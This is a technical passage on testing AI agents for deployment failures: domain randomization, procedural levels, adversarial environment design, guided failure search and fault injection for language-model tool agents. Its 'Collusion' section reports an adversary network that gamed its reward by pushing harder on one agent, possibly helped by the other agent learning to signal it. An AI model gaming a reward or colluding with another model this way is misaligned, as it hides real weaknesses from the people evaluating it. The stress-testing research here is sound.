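In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) derived conditions under which a policy trained this way must do well in reality. They treat the simulator as a set of *M* possible environments, one of which is the real one, and assume that training finds the policy with the highest average score across the set. They define the sim-to-real gap as the best achievable score in the real environment minus the policy's score there, which is the policy's regret. Da and colleagues' gap instead compares a simulated score with a real one.

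The first step of the proof is short. Suppose there is some policy whose regret is at most *C* in every environment. The policy with the highest average score has the lowest average regret, so its average regret is also at most *C*, and its total over all *M* environments is at most *MC*. In the worst case, the whole total falls on the real environment:

Gap ≤ *MC*.

The bound is loose because training on an average gives no protection to any single environment.

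To find a value for *C*, Chen and colleagues construct a policy that uses its memory to learn how the environment behaves while acting in it. For a run of *H* steps this gives

Gap = O( *D* √( *M*³ *H* log(*MH*) ) ),

where *D* limits how many steps it takes, on average, to get from any state to any other by the best route. The gap grows more slowly than *H*, so the loss per step shrinks in long runs. Without a memory, a policy cannot achieve this in the worst case.

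When settings vary continuously, the chance of drawing the real environment exactly is zero. The first step then becomes

Gap ≤ *C* / *p*(ε) + *L*ε.

Here *p*(ε) is the probability of drawing an environment within a distance ε of the real one, and *L* measures how quickly the policy's score changes with that distance. If the ranges are too narrow, or the simulator lacks a physical effect, there may be no simulated environment close to the real one. Then *p*(ε) is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. Peng and colleagues' policies trained without sensor noise are a practical example. So are Tobin and colleagues' vision systems trained on fewer than 1,000 textures, which were much less accurate on real images.

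If the ranges are too wide, *p*(ε) is small. With ten independent settings, doubling the width of every range divides *p*(ε) by 1,024 (2¹⁰) and multiplies the first term of the bound by the same factor. Real robots have done much better than this worst case suggests. For example, Peng and colleagues succeeded with 95 wide ranges.

The theory's assumptions exclude many practical cases. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) points out that the known bounds assume a finite number of possible actions, while most robots choose from a continuous range. For software agents, a more serious restriction is that *D* must be finite, so that the agent can recover from any mistake. A robot arm can usually move back to where it was, but an agent that has paid a customer twice may be unable to recover the money. Chen and colleagues prove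 that without a finite *D*, the gap can grow in proportion to the length of the run, which is the worst possible rate.

### Fitting the ranges to real data

Measurements of the real system can show where the ranges should lie. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyze methods that learn the distribution of settings from a record of what the real system did. From *N* recorded steps, each with a state *s*, an action *a* and a next state *s′*, these methods choose the distribution *q* that makes the record most likely:

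*q̂* = arg max Σ log E_ξ∼*q* [ P_ξ(*s′* | *s*, *a*) ],

where the sum runs over the recorded steps and P_ξ is the simulator's transition function with settings ξ. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the record grows, the fitted distribution closes in on the true settings. The proof assumes that the simulator can reproduce the real system, that only the true settings match the data, and that every recorded step has a probability above zero in the simulator.

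A simulator fitted to a payment company's logs would lose confirmations only as often as the real service does, so a tester looking for double refunds would still have to make lost confirmations more common. The last assumption suggests a check. If the logs contain an event that has zero probability in the simulator, the simulator is missing something that really happens.

*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) examines how to divide effort between taking real measurements, which cost money, and widening the simulator's randomization ranges. It cites earlier work in which 20 to 50 real runs substantially improved a pendulum-control policy trained with randomization. It also cites Valassakis and colleagues, who found that pushing a simulated robot with random forces worked about as well as more elaborate methods that adapt to the real system during use. Random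 forces can stand in for physical effects that the engineers have not identified. A rough software equivalent would be to corrupt or delay tool results at random.

### Games with unseen levels

Randomized settings usually leave the basic layout of an environment alone. Procedural generation changes the layout as well, which makes it possible to test an agent on entirely new levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, a game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, and then tested them on levels they had not seen. For the better of two network designs, the results were:

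| Levels used in training | Success on training levels | Success on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

A developer who tested only on the training levels would have chosen the agent trained on 100 levels, which did worst on new levels. The number of training levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only when agents were trained on about 128,000 mazes.

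The Procgen benchmark extended this to 16 games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues found strong overfitting to small training sets in almost every game, and agents needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap. In another experiment, agents always played the same levels in the same order, as in many older benchmarks. They became competent at the first several levels in most games, but when the order was randomized, almost nothing they had learned carried over to other levels. Larger networks did better on unseen levels. Training on one game took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so the researchers recommended a standard training set of 500 levels per game instead of repeating the full comparison.

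In both studies, the same program made the training levels and the unseen ones. Testing on unseen levels can therefore show that an agent has memorized its training levels, but not that it would fail in a situation the program never produces. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the far right. An agent that had learned only to run right and avoid obstacles would pass every unseen level but fail if the coin were elsewhere. Justesen and colleagues, whom the CoinRun study cites, found that agents' success on levels designed by people depended strongly on which level generator they had trained with.

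Rare failures are also hard to diagnose. The CoinRun agents trained on unlimited levels still failed on 1.7% of unseen ones, or about 170 of the 10,000 attempts behind each result. A tester could rebuild those levels from their random seeds and look for a common cause, but the study reports only the averages. Some failures may also occur because the generator made an impossible level. The Procgen researchers believe that more than 99% of levels in each game are solvable, but do not guarantee that all are. If 0.5% were impossible, a weakness in the agent that caused one failure in 20,000 levels would be hidden among 100 failures on impossible levels.

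More recent benchmarks add disturbances to existing tasks. *Robust-Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 tasks, including robot control and tasks for several agents. A tester can disturb the agent's observations, its actions or the environment's response. The disturbances can be random or adversarial, constant or intermittent, and a tester can combine several. Some tests use disturbances the agent met in training, while others use new ones, which is closer to the situation behind a deployment-only failure. Gu and colleagues found significant deficiencies in both standard learning algorithms and those designed for robustness. They usually judge robustness by performance in the original environment, although they note that other researchers use worst-case performance.

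### How well simulated scores predict real ones

The game experiments show that a fixed set of environments can hide overfitting and that new ones can reveal it. They don't show whether a randomized test predicts how a policy will perform on a real machine. Akkaya and colleagues' results for the block-turning task allow a small check of this, because they ran each policy 500 times in one randomized simulation and ten times on the real hand. The score is the number of successful turns in a row, up to 50. The breadth of the randomization ranges is the average logarithm of their widths, so a higher number means wider ranges.

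| How the policy's ranges were chosen | Breadth | Average score in simulation | Average score on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically, small | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| By hand | −0.35 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, medium | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatically, large | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, extra large | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatically, largest | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

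The five automatic policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real hand, but the simulation badly overestimated the policy with hand-chosen ranges. With the same amount of training, that policy did slightly better than the "large" automatic policy in simulation but about five times worse in reality. This is probably because the simulated test used the same hand-chosen ranges, so the policy was tested on conditions it had trained on, like a CoinRun agent tested on its training levels. The automatic policies had never trained on those ranges directly. With the hand-chosen policy included, the rank correlation between simulated and real scores is 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order.

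Ranking the six policies by the breadth of their ranges gives the same order as ranking them by their real scores. To measure breadth for the policy with hand-chosen ranges, the researchers stopped training it and let the algorithm widen the ranges until the policy failed. This turns a training method into a test of how far conditions can change before a policy fails. The evidence that the test works is thin, since each policy had only ten real trials and the real scores of 2.7 and 3.2 are too close to tell apart. The policies with the widest ranges had also trained longest, so breadth may not be the reason they did better.

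The simulated test was also too easy. For every policy in the table except the weakest, at least half the simulated runs reached or nearly reached the maximum of 50. The test therefore barely separated the two best policies, although one did twice as well as the other in reality. Peng and colleagues' four main policies also ranked in the same order in simulation and on the real arm, but the differences were much larger on the real arm. The policy trained without randomization succeeded in 51% of randomized simulations but in none of its real trials.

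Simulated scores are even less reliable when the models' tests differ in difficulty. As the randomization ranges for Akkaya and colleagues' Rubik's cube vision system widened, its average error in judging the cube's orientation rose from 5.0° to 15.8° on simulated images, because the images became harder. On real images, the error fell from 8.9° to 7.5°. A version trained without randomization had an error of 4.0° on simulated images and 129° on real ones.

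A real machine can also change after the test. OpenAI's earlier block-turning policy averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the same policy after modifying the hand and the rest of the setup, it averaged 4.0.

All these comparisons concern average scores, but finding failures that appear only in deployment requires a test that predicts particular failures. Akkaya and colleagues report one informal observation of this kind. In simulation, the policy was most likely to fail in its first few turns of the cube, before it had learned how the cube behaved. On the real hand, it also seemed to drop the cube more often early in a trial, but the researchers did not count the drops.

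## Experiments with robots, games and web pages: environments chosen to make the agent fail

Random environments expose an agent's weaknesses only by luck. Adversarial environment design instead chooses each new environment based on the agent's results so far. Most experiments use it for training, where hard environments give the agent something to learn, but some researchers have also used it to test finished agents.

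### Low scores and high regret

The simplest adversary searches for environments where the agent scores as low as possible. Dennis and colleagues trained one against a simulated hopping robot. It pushed on the robot's joints at every step and received more reward the worse the robot did. Over the first 300 rounds of training, the researchers gradually raised the limit on its strength from a tenth of the robot's own strength to all of it. At full strength the adversary could make the task impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. Such an adversary wouldn't help a tester either, because it finds situations in which no agent could succeed.

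Regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own, avoids this problem. Suppose a tester gives the refund agent a score of 1 if the customer gets exactly one refund and 0 otherwise, and tries it with three simulated payment services:

| Payment service | Best achievable score | The agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays and confirms | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Never pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
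| Pays but loses every confirmation | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A tester who searches for the lowest score will pick the service that never pays, while one who searches for the highest regret will pick the service that loses confirmations. The choice also depends on how the tester defines success. If an agent could score 1 by telling the customer that the refund had not gone through, it would be possible to succeed with the service that never pays, and an agent that falsely reported a refund there would have a regret of 1.

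Dennis and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret never fails where it could have succeeded. First, every score must be clearly a success or a failure, meaning that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the differences within either group. Second, some policy must succeed wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, because another policy can beat it only with a slightly better success or, where success is impossible, a slightly better failure. Any policy that fails where success was possible has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it cannot have the smallest worst-case regret. The argument does not cover an agent that fails only occasionally, because its average score can lie between the two groups, as the refund agent's 0.95 does.

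### A second agent for comparison

Calculating regret exactly requires the best policy for every environment, which researchers seldom have. Dennis and colleagues estimate it by comparing two agents that learn at the same time, in a method they call PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). The protagonist is the agent they want to train, the antagonist serves as the comparison, and a third network, the adversary, builds the environments. Each round of training has four steps:

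1. The adversary builds an environment. For a maze, it places the agent, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time.
2. Both agents make several attempts.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents score zero. Agents score more for reaching the goal quickly, so the adversary gets the most reward for the easiest mazes that only the antagonist can solve. As the protagonist learns to solve these, the adversary has to build harder ones.

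The researchers then tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people, with 50 attempts per method at each maze. PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a score-minimizing adversary solved Labyrinth in 10% of attempts and never solved Maze, and agents trained with randomly placed obstacles never solved either. Randomly placed obstacles rarely form corridors, while PAIRED's adversary built layouts that closely resembled parts of a maze.

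Dennis and colleagues hoped that such methods would detect "troublesome cases before they appear in deployment settings". Their evidence for this is indirect, because they measured how well agents performed after training, not how many distinct weaknesses the adversary found.

PAIRED is also hard to get working. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways it fails. In the maze task, the adversary has to set more than 169 values before it receives any reward, and it often settles on a narrow range of designs. In a car-racing game, the adversary found simple tracks that only the antagonist could drive. The protagonist never caught up, and after 5 million steps it still could not drive a plain round track.

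Mediratta and colleagues encouraged the networks to vary their choices and had the protagonist imitate the antagonist. With changes like these, PAIRED matched or outperformed the best alternatives. The narrow range of designs would also be a problem in testing, because an adversary that settles on one kind of failure will miss the others.

### Selecting from random environments

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) got better results than PAIRED without training an adversary. The method, prioritized level replay, generates levels at random, tries the agent on each, and keeps those with the highest estimated regret for further training. One of the regret estimates is the agent's highest score so far on a level minus its current expected score there, as predicted by a network trained alongside it, so no second agent is needed.

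The original method trains the agent on both new levels and the ones it keeps, while Jiang and colleagues' version uses new levels only to estimate regret. They prove that if training with their version settles into an equilibrium, the resulting policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. In the racing game, their version trained on half as much data as the original but did better on replicas of 20 Formula One tracks. On the same replicas, agents trained with PAIRED did worse than agents trained on purely random tracks. In mazes, agents trained for 250 million steps with either version of replay clearly outperformed PAIRED agents trained for 3 billion.

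The same approach could reduce the number of runs a test needs. A tester could generate thousands of random situations, run the agent a few times in each, and use the remaining runs on the situations that look worst. Jiang and colleagues warn, however, that selection depends entirely on the quality of the levels the generator proposes, and may not work where useful levels are very rare. The tester could also choose the wrong settings to vary, and neither selection nor a trained adversary can find failures in situations the generator cannot produce.

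### Generated web pages

*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) applied PAIRED to agents that fill in forms on websites. The agents were small networks trained for this task, not language models, but the task was close to that of a modern software agent.

Each agent received an instruction as a list of fields and values, such as a departure date and a destination airport. It read the page as a tree of elements, which is how browsers store pages. At each step it chose an element and a value from the instruction to enter there. It received rewards for correct entries and for completing the task, and a small penalty for every step.

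The adversary assembled websites from 40 ready-made parts, such as text boxes, dropdown menus, navigation bars and shopping carts. It first chose the number of pages, then, at each step, either added a part to a page or added nothing. Of the 40 parts, 26 added a field to the instruction, and most of the others were distractions. Gur and colleagues used ready-made parts because combining arbitrary elements would produce many malformed pages, such as one with the label "First Name" above the username box, where an agent's mistake would be the fault of the test.

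The original PAIRED failed to learn in this setting. Its two agents often had similar scores, especially early in training, so the estimated regret was close to zero and told the adversary little. Gur and colleagues therefore treated whichever agent did better on a site as the antagonist. If the agents' scores are Rᴬ and Rᴾ, the new estimate is

Regret = max(Rᴬ, Rᴾ) − (Rᴬ + Rᴾ)/2 = |Rᴬ − Rᴾ|/2,

which is positive whenever the scores differ. They also encouraged the adversary to add parts when the better agent was doing well and to leave parts out when it was doing badly.

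The test sites covered logging in, entering an address, paying, booking a flight and shopping, each at four levels of difficulty. The agents had not seen these sites in training. With both changes, agents succeeded more than 80% of the time at the easiest level. They also outperformed agents trained on random sites and agents trained on sites that gradually gained more parts.

All the test sites used the same 40 parts as the training sites, so these results don't show how the agents would do on real websites. The parts also varied only what a page contained, not how reliably it responded, so no arrangement of them could have exposed a mistake like the double refund.

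### Searching for failures in a finished agent

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, kept the agent fixed and searched only for its failures. They tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose, and failed if the body fell.

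Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the agent fails from starting condition *x*. A tester who knew *f* would find a failure fastest by running the agent only from the condition where *f* is highest. For the refund agent, that condition is a lost confirmation, where *f* is 5%, so finding the first double payment would take 20 runs on average.

In practice the tester has to learn *f* from observed failures, and a good agent provides very few. The median humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. Uesato and colleagues solved this by learning from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often. The method has four steps:

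1. During training, record each starting condition, the stage of training and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a network on these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. Draw many starting conditions from the ordinary distribution, and run the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted probability.
4. Repeat step 3 with newly drawn conditions until the agent fails.

The table shows the average number of episodes needed to find a first failure. Each entry is the median across five agents, with the range in parentheses.

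| How the tester chose starting conditions | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| By repeating those that caused failures in training | No failures found | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| By predicted probability of failure | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

For the median driving agent, the search took 1.1 minutes instead of 2.7 hours, plus 5 minutes to train the predictor. For the humanoid, it took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, plus 70 minutes of training. Including training, the total time fell by a factor of 27 for driving and 61 for the humanoid, much less than the number of episodes did. The number of episodes matters more when each one takes a lot of time or money, as with a physical robot.

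Repeating old failures resembles the common software practice of keeping a test for every bug a team has fixed. The results show that this method can miss failures, because an agent can learn to handle the exact conditions that once made it fail and still fail in similar ones. For one of the five humanoid agents, none of the old conditions caused a failure any more, and the researchers had to go back to random testing.

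The predictor also reduces the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate by importance sampling. Uesato and colleagues show that the best test draws each starting condition in proportion to its ordinary probability times √*f*(*x*). If failure is four times as likely from one condition as from another, the test should increase its probability by only twice as much. Using the predicted *f*, they needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 to estimate the driving agent's failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These reductions are smaller than for finding a single failure, because a reliable estimate requires samples of every important kind of failure.

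Better estimates also help developers choose which version to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so developers could not use the results to choose among those 36. The version chosen by testing with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

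The method draws its starting conditions from the ordinary distribution, so every failure it finds could also happen in an ordinary run of the simulator. However, it controls only how a run begins. To search for timeouts in the middle of a task, a tester would have to include their timing in the starting condition.

### Adversarial traffic for automated vehicles

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) showed how to choose events during a run as well. Drivers in the United States crash about 1.9 times per million miles, so showing that an automated car is as safe can take hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving. Feng and colleagues surrounded the car with simulated vehicles that mostly behaved like recorded traffic. At critical moments, a trained network set the probability that one of them would make a dangerous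 move, such as cutting in.

Learning when to do this is difficult, because almost nothing relevant to a crash happens in ordinary driving. Feng and colleagues removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They first tried this on the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible. It removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network then learned the task, which it had failed to do with the full data.

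To recover the real crash rate, they used importance sampling, weighting each crash by a product of one factor per time step. The factor is 1 at every step where the test left ordinary traffic behavior unchanged, so a long trip does not in itself make the weights extreme. Importance sampling of long language-model outputs lacks this advantage if the two models differ at every token.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the automated vehicle crashed in 0.32% of these tests, compared with about 1 in 6.3 million tests in ordinary traffic. Estimating its crash rate to within about 30% took 91,000 tests on average instead of 190 million, a 2,100-fold reduction. This was smaller than the roughly 20,000-fold increase in crash frequency because the crashes had uneven weights, so the estimate required about 290 crashes instead of 30. The weighted results agreed with ordinary simulation on the crash rate,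 the types of crash and the difference in speed at impact.

Feng and colleagues then tested a real car on two test tracks, feeding the simulated traffic into its driving system. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each using ordinary traffic. In simulation, the same adversarial traffic also worked for a second driving system without retraining, again reducing the testing needed about 1,000-fold. This is encouraging for developers who want to reuse a test on the next version of an agent.

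The method can still miss failures. When Feng and colleagues trained the network on data from the increasingly dangerous traffic it generated, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy. The tests also varied only the road layout and the other vehicles, so they could not reveal crashes caused by other factors, such as bad weather. The estimated crash rate is for a simulation built from recorded traffic and may differ from the rate on real roads.

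The refund agent's critical moment is its call to the payment service, so a tester could make lost confirmations more likely there and leave the rest of the session unchanged.

### Misleading estimates of regret

Selecting environments by regret works only if the regret estimates are good. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked two common estimates in a simulated robot navigation task, using 2,500 levels spread evenly from ones the agent never solved to ones it always solved. One estimate rose slightly with the agent's success rate, although regret should fall as success rises. The other was so noisy that it often favored levels the agent had already mastered. Both estimates depend on predictions of the agent's future score, and Rutherford and colleagues suspect that those predictions were poor because the robot could see only part of its surroundings.

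Regret itself worked better than the estimates for ranking levels. In another experiment, the researchers used only solvable levels and ranked them by the agent's failure rate, which is close to the true regret on such levels. Agents trained this way did about as well as those trained with the best method in the study. When the researchers also allowed impossible levels, those levels ranked high and the agents did poorly.

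The best method ranked levels by learnability, defined as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. Learnability peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, which makes it useful for training but unsuitable for testing. A lost confirmation, with *p* = 0.95, scores only 0.0475. A situation in which the agent always fails scores zero, although a tester would want to know about it.

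*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) goes further toward measuring what an agent can learn. It scores a level by how much a trial training step on it changes the agent's parameters. On unfamiliar mazes, its agents averaged 0.964 after leaving out the best and worst quarters of the results, compared with 0.808 for the strongest earlier method. But a large parameter change does not show that the agent will fail on that level in use, and an outside tester usually cannot run training steps on a released language model.

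A tester can avoid both the faulty predictions and the training steps by running such a model repeatedly in each situation and counting failures. If the model succeeds at least once, the task is solvable, and its failure rate is the regret. However, this method needs many runs. Even if the confirmation is lost in every run, the refund agent has a 60% chance of getting through ten runs without paying twice, which would make the situation look harmless.

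Rutherford and colleagues also propose a way to measure how an agent performs on the levels where it does worst. They try the agent ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable levels and select a fixed share with the lowest success rates, such as the worst 1%. They then run the agent again on those levels and report only the new results.

The second set of runs is necessary because some levels look bad by chance. If an agent failed in 5% of runs on every level, about 115 of the 10,000 levels would show at least three failures in ten attempts. The worst 1% would therefore seem to have a success rate of 70% or less, although the true rate is 95%. In the navigation task, the training methods had similar average success over all levels but differed clearly on each method's worst levels.

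### Collusion

A search can also find high regret by treating the two agents unequally. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected AI behavior, describes a case from the development of PAIRED. In a robot control task, the adversary chose what forces to apply to the robot as each run went on, instead of beforehand. It applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist than to the antagonist, which raised the estimated regret without exposing any weakness.

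The researchers never fully established how the adversary told the agents apart. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the two agents may have begun visiting different states, which the adversary could then recognize. The antagonist may also have learned to return to states where the adversary could recognize it.

Fixing the environment before either agent acts, as in the maze task, prevents this because both agents face the same conditions. The adversary can still choose environments that suit the antagonist, as it did in the racing game, but the difference in scores then reflects a real difference in what the agents can do.

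A tester comparing a released language model with a reference model can give both the same files, tool errors and scripted customer messages. Neither model learns during the test, so the reference cannot learn to signal to the adversary. If another language model plays the customer and reacts to each reply, unequal treatment is harder to rule out, because the simulated customer might respond more helpfully to one model's style.

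### Failures that the reference agent shares

If the antagonist fails too, PAIRED cannot distinguish a shared weakness from an impossible task. This matters less when failures are occasional, because PAIRED estimates regret using the antagonist's best attempt. Suppose the antagonist, like the refund agent, pays twice in 5% of runs with a lost confirmation. Its best score over several attempts will almost certainly be 1, so the refund agent's estimated regret will still be about 0.05. If both agents paid twice every time, the estimate would be zero.

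Shared failures are a realistic concern for language models, which often learn from similar text. A tester can reduce the risk by using several reference models, but a known solution is safer. For the lost confirmation, a short program that looks up an order's payments before resending a refund can show that the task is solvable. If every test has a solution that earns full marks, the tests with the lowest scores also have the highest regret, so the tester no longer needs a reference agent. Someone still has to write or generate the solutions and check that they are correct.

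### Failures unlike earlier ones

Uesato and colleagues' predictor relies on a different assumption, that the finished agent fails in ways related to the failures of its earlier versions. They illustrate this with a simple case in which the failure probability is a product,

*f*(*x*, version) = *g*(*x*) · *h*(version).

Each version then has its own overall failure rate, *h*, but the relative difficulty of the starting conditions, *g*, stays the same. If an earlier version fails 1,000 times as often, *g* can be estimated from its records about 1,000 times as fast. An error in *h* is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking of the conditions. But the ranking is useless if the finished agent's failures are nothing like the earlier ones.

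They reply that, for the humanoid, their predictor assigned higher failure probabilities to conditions unlike any in the training records, so the search did not ignore unfamiliar cases. Their estimated failure rates also agreed with the results of millions of ordinary episodes, which would be unlikely if the predictor had missed a common kind of failure. As a safeguard, they suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, so that the method never takes more than about twice as long as random testing alone.

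For a released language model, the earlier versions could be checkpoints saved during training, smaller models of the same family, or the previous release. The developer has all of these, but an outside tester may have only the previous release. To check the assumption, a tester can train a predictor on the failures of older releases and see whether it predicts the known failures of the latest one.

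The connection may be weaker than in Uesato and colleagues' experiments, for two reasons. Developers fix many known failures before release, so those that remain may be of kinds that earlier tests did not reveal. More capable agents also reach situations that weaker ones never did. If an earlier version seldom issued refunds, its records will contain few examples of issuing the same refund twice.

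Random testing would then be the main protection, weak as it is against rare failures.

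## Experiments on software agents: injected faults, noise and misleading tools

Testers can randomize a software agent's environment without building a new simulator. A language-model agent usually reads its environment as text: the user's request, the list of tools and the result of each tool call. A program called a test harness passes this text to the agent and can alter any of it first.

Fault injection means deliberately causing errors to see how a system responds. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) borrows the method from chaos engineering, which Netflix developed by making parts of its own production systems fail on purpose.

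### How a harness perturbs an agent

The examples below come from *AgentRobustBench*, which sorts its perturbations by the four parts of an environment that can differ between testing and real use.

| What the harness changes | Ordinary test | Perturbed test |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent reads | The user asks for a "type of gene mutation" | The user asks for "teh type of gene mutaiton" |
| Which tools it has | One tool called AddAgenda adds an event to a calendar | A second tool, also called AddAgenda, has no description and no parameters |
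| What it reads about the tools' cost | The user asks for a calendar entry | The user asks for a cheap option, and an extra tool has a name ending in "Budget" but a description listing a higher cost |
| How the tools respond | The agent calls a tool to look up a bank balance | The call returns a message that the tool timed out |

A tester can make most of these changes in advance by editing the test data, but has to inject a failed call during the run, because the error appears only after the agent has acted.

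### What the perturbations cost

*AgentRobustBench*, originally titled *When Simulation Lies*, applies 22 perturbations to 199 tasks from five older benchmarks. Each task is a single request with a known correct tool call. The researchers tested 20 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI. Without perturbations, the models got 52% to 78% of the tasks right.

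Noisy text lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points for every model. Extra or duplicate tools lowered it by about 15 points on average, failed calls by about 30, and misleading information about the tools by about 40.

The small figure for noisy text is an average over typos and three kinds of rewording. Rewording made almost no difference, but typos alone lowered scores by about 8 points. Some of the typos changed names that the agent had to copy into its call, such as "Smmith" for "Smith", so a few of these errors may have been caused by a flaw in the test.

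Larger models did not reliably handle failed calls better. Qwen3 lost 38 points to failed calls with 32 billion parameters and 29 with 8 billion. Between the same two sizes, the loss rose from 30 to 40 points in the LoopTool family and hardly changed in the MUA-RL family. With 199 tasks, each loss is uncertain by about 7 points, so the results show no clear benefit from size but don't establish that larger models lose more.

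The figure of 40 points for misleading information is probably too high. Two of the six perturbations of this kind use abbreviated names. In one example, a user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the agent has both the original tool, country_info.capital, and an added one, cou_info.cap. The test gives credit only for calling the added tool, although nothing in the request rules out the original. *AgentRobustBench* attributes such errors to a bias toward familiar names, but a developer might well call them correct behavior. The average loss is about 55 points for the two abbreviated variants and about 31 for the other four.

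The unperturbed score covers all 199 tasks, while each perturbation of this kind applies to 116 on average. Some of the loss may therefore come from the difference in tasks rather than from the perturbations.

### Which recoveries earn credit

The harness discards the agent's first call and returns an error message. It then scores only the agent's next response, giving full credit for repeating the correct call and none for anything else.

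*AgentRobustBench* describes the differences between types of error as small compared with the differences between models. Averaging its results over the 21 models gives a different impression:

| Error message | Average loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Response could not be read | 14 |
| Timeout | 15 |
| Server error | 23 |
| Response had an unexpected format | 30 |
| Too many requests | 43 |
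| Credentials rejected | 49 |

The losses are largest where an immediate retry is often a bad idea. When a service has received too many requests, the client needs to wait, and a service that has rejected a password will usually reject it again. Reporting the problem to the user is sensible in both cases, but the test counts it as a failure. Leaving out these two errors reduces the average loss from failed calls to about 21 points.

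Some of the remaining failures are real weaknesses. In one example, a 3-billion-parameter model had the user's access token and correctly requested an account balance. When the request timed out, it asked the user for the token again. Looking up a balance changes nothing, so the model could safely have repeated the call.

With a refund, however, these rules give full marks to an agent that sends it again without checking, and zero to one that first looks up the payments on the order, because the lookup is not the expected call. A developer who used this score to choose between two versions of the refund agent could end up choosing the one that more often issues duplicate refunds.

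The test also could not catch the double payment. The harness never carries out the first call, so it cannot produce a refund that succeeds and then times out. The researchers list eight more failures they would like to add, including a tool that reports success without doing anything, but not a tool that does its job and reports an error.

The benchmark also gives little information about repeated or combined faults. In a side experiment with one 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 14.6% when the timeout recurred on retries, up to three times. Another experiment combined a typo with a misleading tool. Accuracy was 6.9% with or without the typo, which is so low that a second fault could make little difference.

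### Links to documented failures

The researchers linked each perturbation to a published study or a GitHub bug report. They reread the reports to confirm them, and acknowledge that four of the 22 perturbations have no single report that matches exactly.

Some of the other tests also match only loosely the reports they are based on. The report behind the timeout test describes software with no default time limit, which left agents waiting forever, but the test gives the agent a clear message that the call has timed out. The report behind the duplicate-tools test describes two servers that registered a tool under the same name, which froze OpenAI's agent software. Neither failure came from a bad decision by a model, so a test of the model alone could not have reproduced it.

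The software around a model can also handle errors before the model sees them. *MiroFlow* (2026), an open-source framework for research agents, has its own procedure for retrying any model or tool call. In such a framework, a model that reacts badly to timeouts might rarely see one. But if the framework automatically repeated a refund whose confirmation had been lost, even a careful model could not prevent the double payment. To find failures that appear only in deployment, testers therefore have to inject faults between the framework and the outside service.

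### Randomized training and unseen errors

The same researchers tested whether domain randomization, which had helped robots cope with conditions missing from their simulators, would do the same for software agents. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 examples, each with one of 16 perturbations to the text or the tools. The training included no failed tool calls. They compared this model with a public one trained from the same starting point by the same method, but on unperturbed examples.

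The public model and the one with randomized training both got about 64% of the ordinary tasks right. Failed calls lowered the score by 31.5 points for the public model and 23.1 for the other, so the training reduced the loss by about 27%. Replacing only half the examples with perturbed ones worked about as well.

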